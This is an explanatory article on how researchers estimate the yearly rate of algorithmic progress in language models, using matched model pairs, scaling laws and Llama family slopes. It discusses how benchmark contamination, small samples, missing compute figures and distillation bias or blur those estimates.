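# Data contamination and small samples in estimates of AI algorithmic progress

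## What an estimate of algorithmic progress measures

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Researchers count this computation, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. If reaching some level took 10²⁴ FLOP last year and takes a third of that now, algorithmic progress over the year was 3×. For language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, central estimates run from about 3× to about 60× a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites this whole range without choosing a figure from it. The range is wide partly because few models have the published data that an estimate needs, and partly because researchers measure ability with public tests, called benchmarks, whose questions later models may have seen in training.

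On a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, one kind of model trained at several sizes traces a rising curve. A better method, such as a new network design or cleaner training text, moves the curve to the left, so that every level of capability takes less compute. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls the size of that shift the compute efficiency gain. Multiplying a model's actual training compute by this gain gives its effective compute, the amount the old methods would have needed for the same result.

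Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write the same idea as a formula:

capability = f(A × C)

Here C is training compute, A is a multiplier for the quality of the methods, and A × C is effective compute. The yearly rate r is the factor by which A grows in a year. Since capability depends only on effective compute, a developer who waits a year can reach the same capability with C/r training compute.

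Effective compute also grows because developers spend more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5× a year. Combined with algorithmic progress of 3× a year, effective compute would grow 15× a year, with better methods accounting for about 41% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. With algorithmic progress of 60×, the figures would be 300× and 72%. Some forecasters quote this share instead of the rate. Eli Lifland's best guess in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* is a 55% share, or about 6.3× a year.

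Using a single multiplier A means assuming that the curve keeps its slope as it moves. If new methods help large models more than small ones, the rate of progress varies along the curve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that compute requirements fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. They had too little data to test this and assumed one rate for all scales.

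The term "algorithmic progress" can also include better data and training techniques, as it does on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, and Anson Ho prefers "software progress" for that reason. He points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient. He does not think the two designs look different enough to explain a gain that large, and he suspects that much of it came from better training data.

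### Units and ingredients

Researchers report the rate as a halving time, a yearly factor or a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found a halving time of roughly 8 months. With a halving time of exactly 8 months, a year holds 12/8 = 1.5 halvings, so the yearly rate is 2^1.5, or about 2.8×. The base-10 logarithm of 2.8 is 0.45, so the same rate is 0.45 orders of magnitude a year. A capability that took 10²⁴ FLOP would take 5 × 10²³ after eight months and about 3.5 × 10²³ after twelve. The halving time in months for a yearly rate r is 12 × ln 2 / ln r. People usually round 2.8× to "3× a year", which strictly means a halving time of 7.6 months.

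Averages belong on the logarithmic scale too. Halfway between 3× and 60× is about 13×, the square root of their product, and not 31.5×.

Figures converted to the same unit can still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months and treats them as independent sources that reach almost the same conclusion. The conversions are right, but the first figure is Ho and colleagues' estimate for training, and the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The third comes from the falling price of inference, which means running models that developers have already trained. The efficiency of inference can improve at a different pace from that of training.

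An estimate based on existing models requires each model's training compute, release date and a measure of its capability. Training compute is often missing because many developers do not publish it. Researchers must choose the measure of capability, and a rate of progress estimated with one measure may not hold for another. Ho and colleagues (2024) used the accuracy with which models predict text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a text collection, while Whitfill and colleagues used the length of software task that a model can complete half the time.

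Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model. Recent "reasoning" models generate long working before they answer, which raises their scores but uses more inference compute. In an estimate that counts only training compute, the whole improvement appears as greater efficiency.

### Catch-up and the frontier

Suppose a laboratory is the first to reach some level of capability, using 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and somebody later reaches the same level with 10²⁴. Scher (2025) calls this fall in required compute over time "catch-up progress" in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Anyone who knows the release date, training compute and capability of enough models can observe it directly.

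Progress at the frontier concerns capability levels that no model has reached yet. Measuring it means estimating how much faster the best available capability rises, for a given growth in compute, because methods improve. That requires a counterfactual, such as what the methods of 2012 would have achieved with far more compute than anyone used with them at the time. Researchers usually estimate this by training a family of models at affordable sizes with the old methods and extrapolating.

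Catch-up may well be faster, because followers know that the result is possible and sometimes know how the pioneer achieved it. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Anson Ho cites DistilBERT, an early case, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Estimates usually count only the small model's compute, so distillation appears as a very large efficiency gain. It does much less to advance the frontier. If the largest model so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distilling from it lets developers match it with less compute, but does not let the next model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP surpass it.

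Estimates can similarly overstate progress when the first model to reach a capability threshold used more compute than it needed. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model past one threshold. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. Scher acknowledges that the field did not make an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week.

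On the other hand, better methods matter more at the frontier if extra compute yields smaller and smaller gains there, though Scher is unsure how strongly returns diminish on practical tasks.

The choice of which models to include in the data depends on what the estimate is meant to measure. Ho and colleagues (2025) removed distilled models because they wanted the relation between a model's capability and the compute of its own final training run. Scher kept them because anyone catching up can use existing models. Both choices are reasonable for their purpose, but the resulting figures measure different quantities. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who criticised Scher's method at length, would also use separate rates for catching up with models such as Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. He nevertheless agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up.

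Forecasters use these rates to estimate AI timelines, the spread of capabilities, and the effects of automating AI research. Forecasts of AI timelines, meaning the dates by which AI might reach some threshold, convert better methods into equivalent compute. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report did so, according to the history in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* starts from 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, an older figure from computer vision. The spread of capabilities depends on how quickly others can catch up. An actor with a fixed supply of compute, a thousandth of that behind a frontier model, would take 6.3 years to match the model at 3× a year and 1.7 years at 60×. Barnett argues that regulators who cap training compute would therefore have to keep lowering the cap, and that at some point dangerous models might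 fit on clusters too small to monitor. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress with no added chips or staff. One of his two conditions is that efficiency grows faster than research effort, which on his central figures means faster than about 2.4× a year. His central estimate is about 2.5×. Learning that rate exactly would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about the outcome, against 24% for all its other inputs together. His rate refers mainly to inference, with training estimates as support, so a better figure for training would resolve only part of the uncertainty about it.

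### The main estimates

Most language models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, and in post-training, developers shape it into an assistant or a reasoning model. The estimates below differ in how much of post-training they capture. The halving times are calculated from the central estimates.

| Estimate | Stage of training | Central yearly rate | Halving time | Interval |
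|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024); historical, models from 2012–2023 | Pre-training only | About 3× | About 8 months | 95%: 1.8× to 6.3× as published; 1.5× to 64× on updated data |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 4.6 months | 1× to 50× across three model families |
| Scher (2025) | Mostly pre-training; scores include post-training gains | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean); overall judgement 20× | 3 or 2 months; 2.8 months | 80%: 2× to 200×, for the overall judgement |
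| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training; scores include post-training gains | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 95%: 2× to 37× |
| Anson Ho (2026), personal judgement | All training, including post-training | 10× | 3.6 months | 80%: 2× to 50× |

People still cite the 2024 paper most readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of roughly 2–6× a year, which matches the interval Ho and colleagues first published. But the paper is out of date as a description of current progress, because its data stop in 2023, before the first reasoning models, and it excludes post-training by design.

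The intervals are of different kinds. A 95% confidence interval comes from a statistical procedure, an 80% interval in this table records what one person believes, and the range from Ho and colleagues (2025) mostly reflects which of three families of Llama models they used to calibrate their method. With the updated interval for the 2024 paper, all five intervals contain the full range from 2× to 37× a year, or halving times from twelve months down to a little over two months.

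The five estimates are also not independent. Anson Ho is first author of two of the other papers, and his own figure is a judgement he formed after reading all four. Scher took training-compute figures from Epoch AI, where Ho works, and so did Whitfill and colleagues. Ho doubts that different methods all point to rapid progress by coincidence. That seems fair as far as the methods go, but an error in the shared compute data could still affect several of the estimates at once.

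Even within one paper, the central estimate depends on the question being asked. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated 6× by following the models that were most capable at release, and 9× by following those with the best methods for their compute. When they directly compared the compute that successive models needed for similar capability, the median was around 10×, and individual values ranged from 2× to 400×.

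Post-training remains the largest gap in coverage. Developers publish little about how much compute they use for it, so nobody can fit a trend. Anson Ho's survey lists gains of 5× to 30× from individual post-training techniques and about 10× from early reasoning models on some benchmarks. These are one-off gains, so they cannot go into the table as yearly rates.

### Imprecision and bias

A small sample makes an estimate imprecise. Anson Ho gives an extreme example. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain each month compounds to 5¹², or about 240 million×, per year. This rate is implausible because, when two models are released so close together, inefficient training of the older model or an error in either compute estimate outweighs any trend. Another pair might give an equally large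 error in the opposite direction, and such errors tend to cancel over many pairs.

Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data, causes bias, an error that does not average out as the sample grows. Suppose the true rate is 3× a year, and each year's models were trained on more of the test questions than the previous year's, enough to raise their scores as much as doubling training compute would. The measured rate is then 6× a year. Adding models to the sample narrows the interval around 6× but does not bring the estimate closer to 3×.

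The size of the bias depends on how much more contamination raises the scores of newer models than those of older ones. If it raised every score by the same amount, the estimated rate of progress would be correct. But newer models may have been trained on more of the test questions, because the questions had been public for longer, and this would push the estimate up. Shah raised this concern about Scher's figures, but guessed that the effect was probably small. He also noted that developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them for benchmarks. Anson Ho thinks such tuning should make one slightly more sceptical of fast rates, "but not by that much", though he wishes he could be more precise.

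Both men were guessing, and the intervals in the table cannot be used to check their guesses. An interval computed by resampling a set of benchmark scores measures how much the estimate depends on which models are in the set. If the newer models' scores are all somewhat too high, they will be too high in every resample, and the interval will not reflect the error.

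## Finding models that can be compared, and why there are few

To measure catch-up progress directly, researchers need matched pairs of models that have about the same capability and known training compute but were released at different times. Most models cannot be paired because their training compute is unknown or because they share no informative test with another model.

### How models drop out

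Ho and colleagues (2024) began with more than 400 language models. They took most of the data from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. Their equation needed four facts about each model: its publication date, its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training text, and its perplexity on a standard test text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Only 231 models had all four. Some papers left out the parameter count, and teams had tested their models on different texts.

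Ho and colleagues then kept at most three models from each paper, which removed about 50 more. Models from one paper usually share the same methods, and counting each as an independent observation would make the result look more certain than it is. That left about 180 models covering eleven years. When the team excluded transformers, the network type behind today's language models, they lost about half the data. The central estimate of the halving time hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so they could no longer tell whether efficiency had improved at all. Tadepalli still relied on the 231-model estimate in October 2026.

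Newer studies mostly use benchmark scores instead of perplexity, and each benchmark can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older language test. Models released years apart therefore often have no benchmark in common that can measure the difference between them.

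Ho and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by combining 38 benchmarks into one capability score. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, B's scores allow A and C to be compared. The method needs plenty of overlap, so the team dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. That left 179 models with 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 there would be if every model had been tested on every benchmark.

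Many of the scores came from outside sources, which had tested models with different prompts and supporting software. Where a model had several results on the same benchmark, the team kept the highest, which favours models that people have tested in more ways. The 2024 data had a similar weakness. The team had excluded non-standard tests but warned that researchers might have moved to more favourable ways of measuring perplexity over the years. The team still thought the measured gains were too large for this to explain.

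To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues (2025) needed capability scores and also had to know how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. They worked this out from model families, which are models of different sizes trained with the same algorithms and data. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data for this, with four models each. Their 6× estimate depends most on this step, which used only those 12 models.

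They also compared models of similar capability directly by sorting them into bands 0.3 points wide on the capability scale. Each band held 6 to 12 models, and only those that had set a new low for training compute counted towards the trend.

Scher's sample shrinks in the same way. At his lowest capability threshold, 89 models had an estimate of training compute, 80 had one that was at least moderately reliable, and 61 had one in the most reliable category. At a threshold of 60 points, near the top of his scale, those counts fell to five, three and two. Even at the lowest threshold, only seven of the 80 models with at least moderately reliable estimates had used less compute than every earlier model that reached it.

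### Missing and mistaken compute figures

The public still knows little about the largest training runs in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that they have "likely exceeded" 10²⁶ FLOP.

Some developers do disclose chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, particularly for models that anyone can download. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, compares 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 for Llama 3.1 405B with 2.788 million on the less powerful H800 for DeepSeek-V3. Llama used about 11 times as many chip-hours, but the ratio of operations may be different because the two models used different chips.

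Epoch AI's *Estimation* page explains how to convert such disclosures into FLOP. One method multiplies chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and by its utilisation, the share of that speed achieved in training, which is typically 30–50% for large runs. *OpenAI's gpt-oss is already old news* quotes OpenAI's figure of 2.1 million H100-hours for its open model gpt-oss-120b from the model's documentation. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format, so the run took between 2.3 and 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on utilisation. The result also depends on the number format. For one older medical model, whose developers did not report such details, Epoch AI says the estimate could be off by a factor of 4.

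The other method, which Epoch AI prefers when it has the information, counts operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads. For each token, a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and only these active parameters count towards the compute estimate. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active. Using the total would make the estimate 5.8 times too high.

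When a developer has published neither chip-hours nor sizes, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores, assuming that the model is about as efficient as others with similar scores. These figures can't be used to estimate algorithmic progress, because that efficiency is what the researcher wants to measure. Epoch AI warns against using them in analyses that relate benchmarks to compute.

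Mistakes in the data can have a large effect on the estimates. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200× a year, mainly because the database had wrong compute figures for a couple of models. His method is especially sensitive to such errors because it selects the model with the least compute at each capability level. A model whose compute figure is much too low will often set the trend, while one whose figure is much too high is usually excluded unless it was the first model at that level.

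Models missing from the data altogether can also bias the estimates. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model in Grok 3's capability tier, and may have used less compute, but it had no good compute estimate. Grok 3 was used as the starting point instead, which probably made the measured fall in compute too steep. At the low end, GPT-4 is the first model in Scher's data to pass four thresholds, because weaker predecessors such as GPT-3.5 Turbo lack compute figures. Gaps can also make progress look too slow. Epoch AI notes that models with less training compute are less likely to be publicly documented, and some of these may be the most efficient of their time.

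### How precise a pair can be

The yearly rate from a matched pair, in orders of magnitude, is

rate = log₁₀(F₁/F₂) / Δt

where F₁ is the older model's training compute, F₂ is the newer model's, and Δt is the time between their releases in years. If the newer model needed a tenth of the compute and came out two years later, the rate is 1/2 = 0.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3.2× a year.

Suppose that each compute figure has an independent error with a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude. The variances add, so the logarithm of the ratio has an error of √2·s, and the rate has a standard error of

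√2·s / Δt

Epoch AI labels a compute figure "Confident" if its 90% interval is within a factor of 3, "Likely" if within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" if within a factor of 31. If the errors are normally distributed on a log scale, s is about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. The table gives the resulting standard error as a factor by which to multiply or divide the yearly rate.

| Compute figures for both models | s | Gap of 7.5 months | Gap of one year | Gap of three years |
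|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Likely | 0.6 | 23 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| Speculative | 0.9 | 110 | 19 | 2.7 |

Even with the best grade of data, we cannot use two models released 7.5 months apart to distinguish progress of 5× a year from 20× a year. A longer gap helps a great deal, but models released three years apart are less likely to share a useful benchmark.

The formula overstates the uncertainty in the ratio when the two errors are positively correlated. Estimates for two models from the same developer may rest on the same assumption about utilisation, and any error in that assumption cancels out of the ratio. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, the factor of 4.8 falls to 3.0.

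The formula assumes that the two models are equally capable, but real pairs match only roughly. In the three Llama families, a tenfold increase in compute raised the capability score by about 0.39 points on average. Two models at opposite ends of a 0.3-point band therefore differ in capability by the equivalent of a sixfold increase in compute. In November 2026 Epoch AI moved its capability index to a Bayesian statistical model, which gives better-founded uncertainty estimates and lets researchers compare two models directly. That should make it easier to judge whether a pair matches.

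### Three real pairs

The rate of 5¹² a year, or 8.4 orders of magnitude, came from comparing Grok 4 and GPT-5. With s = 0.3, a gap of one month gives that rate a standard error of 5.1 orders of magnitude. The estimate is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, which is too few to rule out no progress.

The result probably has more to do with the companies' choices. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 scores 0.14 points higher than Grok 4 on the scale of Ho and colleagues (2025), which is worth about 2.3× in compute. Correcting for that difference would make the implied rate even higher, so a poor match between the models doesn't explain the result.

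Scher examined a more useful pair from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B. The older model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. The formula gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher added 10% for post-training, for a total of 8.6 × 10²⁴. He estimated 7.8 × 10²³ for the newer model, an elevenfold reduction. The rate is log₁₀(11)/0.625 = 1.67 orders of magnitude a year, or 47×. With s = 0.3, the range within one standard error is about 10× to 220× a year.

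The newer model also scored higher than the older model, so matching it exactly might have taken even less compute. But Scher tested the newer model in its "thinking" mode, as a reasoning model. He therefore also compared the two base models, the versions before post-training, on a different set of benchmarks and found them very close, so the reduction in compute is not just an effect of longer reasoning. Still, Scher picked these models partly because both were near the limit of compute efficiency at release, so comparing them reveals little about how much typical models improved.

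GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are about five years apart and used about the same training compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with about 16,000 questions. Anson Ho of Epoch AI converted this difference in capability into compute using the relation between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. He estimated algorithmic progress at 2× to 5× a year.

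Over five years, those rates correspond to a total reduction of between 32× and about 3,100×, so a hundredfold uncertainty in the total becomes a 2.5-fold uncertainty in the yearly rate. Errors in the compute figures, at s = 0.3, would add a factor of only about 1.2. The conversion from score to compute is probably a bigger problem. Successive GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, so the relation overstates the effect of compute and lowers the estimated rate. The newer model's reasoning raises the estimate, as would any MMLU questions in its training data.

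### Efficiency differs between models of the same age

Comparing a single pair of models would be unreliable even with perfect compute figures, because some models are much more efficient than others released at the same time. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with a training compute estimate and a score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general ability. Only 122 of them came from ten major developers.

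Among those developers' models, after allowing for release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. If that spread follows a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is about 0.63 orders of magnitude, twice the error of a "Confident" compute figure. A rate estimated from two models drawn at random from one developer would then have an error factor of about 26 if they were released 7.5 months apart, and about 2 if they were released three years apart. Some of this spread must come from errors in scores and compute estimates, so it should not simply be added to the figures in the table.

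Researchers can avoid some of the problem by comparing only the most efficient models of each period, but then the result depends heavily on whose models they include. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest amount of training compute that had been enough to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing. Over roughly two years, it fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers, or 7× a year, and by a factor of about 8,000 with small developers included, or 90× a year.

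### Whether distilled models belong in the data

Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded distilled models and Scher included them, because their estimates serve different purposes. The choice can change a comparison a great deal, since the recorded compute of a distilled model does not include that of the larger "teacher" model. Suppose a teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a student trained on its outputs took 10²⁴. The student's own training took a tenth of the teacher's compute, but adding the teacher's training brings the student's total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the teacher's. If the teacher's compute is divided equally among ten students, each student's total is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the teacher's.

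Developers who are catching up don't have to supply the compute that trained the teacher model, and Scher considers it unprincipled to leave distilled models out of an estimate of catch-up. A regulator who wants to know how soon a small group could reproduce today's capabilities should likewise count only the compute that group would need to use itself. Scher accepts that this depends on access, since a company can refuse to let rivals use its models.

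It is hard to exclude all distilled models, because developers often do not say how they trained a model. Ho and colleagues mention that o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Many recent models have also learned from synthetic data (text that other models wrote), and the team did not know how much of it should disqualify a model.

They therefore repeated the analysis with distilled models included. This added a fourth family, Qwen 2.5, and lowered the central estimate only from 6× to about 5× a year. Each estimate is well within the other's uncertainty range, so the dispute matters less for this data set than one would expect in principle. It could matter more for Scher's method, in which one distilled model trained with very little compute can set the trend for a whole capability level.

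Models can also differ greatly in efficiency without distillation. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online reply in a debate about the sources of progress, compares three model families, Gopher, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. It says that the compute they need to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, differs by more than 10×, even though their developers used neither distillation nor data resembling the benchmark.

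### Post-training and inference

Epoch AI records the compute for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) separately from its main training figure, and Scher's figures mostly cover only pre-training. If post-training used the same share of compute in both models, the omission cancels out of their compute ratio. But if the newer model's post-training used as much compute as its pre-training, and the older model's used almost none, the newer model's true compute is twice the recorded figure. For models released 7.5 months apart, that would inflate the estimated yearly rate of progress by a factor of 2^1.6, or about 3.

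Scher believes that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of his models. At 10%, the same calculation gives a factor of only about 1.2. He names Grok 4 as an exception, and the error will grow if more developers raise post-training compute relative to pre-training.

Inference compute is harder to deal with, because a developer can trade it against training compute. Tadepalli cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut inference compute by a factor of about 10. By that estimate, a model that uses ten times as much inference compute could match one with 10 to 100 times its training compute, without any improvement in methods.

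Qwen3-30B-A3B produced about 60 million tokens on the tests in Scher's capability index, against 8.5 million for Qwen2.5-72B. But it uses only about 3 billion active parameters for each token, compared with 72 billion in the older model. On a rough estimate of two operations per active parameter for each token, it did about a third as much arithmetic, so its higher score did not come from extra inference compute.

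The newer model cost more money to run, however. At the prices Scher thought most realistic, the tests cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one. He thinks such sums are too small to matter for dangerous uses, where the main question is whether a model can do the task at all. Shah disagrees about economically useful work. He thinks running costs do matter there, and that a fall in training compute alone would overstate how much cheaper a capability has become.

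## Turning a handful of models into a yearly rate

With more than one matched pair, researchers have to decide how to combine the models into a single rate. Some fix a level of capability and draw a line through the most efficient models that reached it. Others fit an equation in which performance depends on both scale and date. Researchers can also measure how much extra compute improves performance within a model family, and attribute the rest of the improvement to better methods.

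### Lines at a fixed capability

Scher's method requires no theory of how capability depends on compute. For each threshold on his capability index, he:

- listed every model that scored at least that much, in order of release
- kept only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list
- fitted a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of their compute against release date.

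If the fitted line falls by s orders of magnitude a year, the yearly rate is 10^s. At a threshold of 20 points, 51 models qualified, and eight of them set a new low for compute between March 2023 and July 2025. The line fitted to these eight falls by 0.93 orders of magnitude a year, or 8.6×. At 45 points, 15 models qualified and six set a new low, all within seven months of 2025. The line fitted to these six falls by 4.48 orders of magnitude a year, or about 30,000×. The fall over the seven months is about 330×, and extrapolating it to a full year means assuming that the same pace would have continued.

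Scher's two headline figures come from the same 12 slopes. One is the median, 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16×. The other is a mean of 1.76, or 57×, which he rounds to 60×. He weighted the thresholds in that mean by judgement and gave no weight to the highest ones, where at most two models had set a low. The slope at the 45-point threshold accounts for 30% of the mean, and without it the figure would be 25×. The 12 slopes also share data, because a model that scores 45 counts at every lower threshold too, so they contain much less information than 12 separate measurements would.

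Ho and colleagues (2025) set both a lower and an upper limit for each capability level, so that a much more capable model would not count as a match. They fitted a line in each of their overlapping capability bands where at least three models had set a new low. Ten bands qualified, and their slopes ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The bands from 1.3 to 1.6 and from 1.4 to 1.7 share two-thirds of their range, but the first gave 300× a year and the second gave 10×. They consider the method quite unreliable and use it only to check their main estimate.

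In a similar check, Ho and colleagues (2024) looked for later models that matched the perplexity of three older ones, Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher. The halving times were 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months, or 1.7×, 4.1× and 3.3× a year. Ho and colleagues did not rely on these figures either, because the result depended so much on which older model they chose.

### A scaling law with a time term

Most models in a data set match no other model closely, and the line method ignores them. To use them all, Ho and colleagues (2024) started from a scaling law, an equation for how a model's errors decrease as the model and its training text grow. Hoffmann and colleagues had published this one in 2022:

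L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its text became. A, B, α and β are constants that the researcher estimates from data.

Ho and colleagues then let both of the shrinking terms fall with time as well:

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−ut) + (B/D^β) × e^(−vt)

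Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and u and v describe how fast methods improve. After t years, the factor e^(−ut) has the same effect on the loss as multiplying N by e^(ut/α). A developer can therefore reach the same loss with fewer parameters, and the number needed halves when ut/α = ln 2. The same argument applies to the training text, which gives two halving times:

T_N = (α/u) × ln 2

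T_D = (β/v) × ln 2

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two yearly rates multiply, and the halving time for compute is

T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

The yearly rate is e^(u/α + v/β).

The fitted values were α = 0.068, u = 0.004, β = 0.040 and v = 0.036. These give a T_N of 11.8 years and a T_D of 9.2 months, which combine to a halving time of 8.7 months, or 2.6× a year. The published median is 8.4 months because Ho and colleagues took it from repeated fits rather than from these rounded values.

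The data do not reliably separate progress due to better use of text (or better text) from progress due to better use of parameters. These figures attribute nearly all of it to text, but the 95% intervals for both u and v include zero. When one estimate is higher the other is lower, so the combined rate is more stable than either part.

The result is also sensitive to α and β, which are small numbers in the denominators. Raising β from 0.040 to 0.062, the upper end of its interval, with nothing else changed, would lower the rate from 2.6× to 1.9× a year. At the lower end, 0.023, the rate would be 5.1×.

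To get a usable fit, Ho and colleagues also estimated A and B separately for each of their three test texts and set E to zero, because the data could not determine it. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, so the central estimate does not depend much on which version is used. Whitfill later noticed a bug in the code that did not change the numbers very much, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

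A constant exponential rate is a strong assumption. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies that better methods improved models as much as using about 22,000 times more compute would have. Ho and colleagues found no gain even half that large between any two models in their data. They point out that early researchers probably never trained a language model with enough compute to make such a comparison possible.

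### Slopes from model families

For their main estimate, Ho and colleagues (2025) used a simpler equation, with a capability score in place of loss:

C = k ln F + b

C is the model's capability score and F is its training compute. The slope k measures how much C rises with compute, so multiplying F by ten raises C by 2.3k. The intercept b stands for the quality of the model's methods and data.

They estimated k within each of the three Llama families. They then calculated b = C − k ln F for every model with a compute figure, and measured how fast b rose among the models that were most capable when released. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with less compute, and the yearly rate is

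r = e^(Δb/k)

The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year. The rate is e^(0.297/0.168) = e^1.77, or 5.9×, which is the published estimate of about 6×.

Small changes in the slope k change the yearly rate a lot because k is in the exponent. With Δb held at 0.297, the Llama 2 slope of 0.20 gives 4.4× a year and the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12 gives 11.9×. Each slope comes from only four models, so switching from one set of four to another can change the rate almost threefold.

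In practice the effect is larger, because b depends on k too. If extra compute adds less capability, more of the improvement must have come from better methods. Ho and colleagues therefore recalculated Δb for each family's slope. The table gives their results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Family used for k | k | Δb | Rate, following the most capable models | Rate, following the models with the highest b |
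|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) | 8× (6× to 10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) | 4× (3× to 6×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) | 30× (20× to 40×) |

The rates are heavily rounded. Recalculating the Llama 3.1 figure from the rounded k and Δb gives 28×, not 20×.

The Llama 3.1 models account for most of the spread. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope than of the other two, and do not know why it is so low. Distillation of the smaller models would be one explanation, but as far as they know, Meta did not distil them. They kept the family in the average because they had no strong reason to leave it out.

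A little algebra shows how much depends on k. Suppose that the capability of the best models rises by ΔC a year and their compute grows by a factor of G. Then Δb = ΔC − k ln G, and the yearly rate becomes

r = e^(ΔC/k) / G

Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 points a year. For G, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1× a year. With these two numbers, slopes of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.12 give rates of 3.8×, 5.2× and 24× a year. These are close to the published 4×, 5× and 20×, so nearly all the disagreement between the families comes from their slopes, which measure how much capability rises with compute.

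### One data set, several answers

Ho and colleagues (2025) also estimated the rate in other ways from the same benchmark results. The table lists these methods in order of estimated rate.

| Source of k | Models that set the trend | k | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line through all models | Most capable at release | 0.22 | 2.7× |
| One line through all models | Highest b at release | 0.22 | 3.5× |
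| Average of three families | Most capable at release | 0.168 | 6× |
| Average of three families | Highest b at release | 0.168 | 9× |
| None (capability bands) | Lowest compute in each band | none | 10× (median) |
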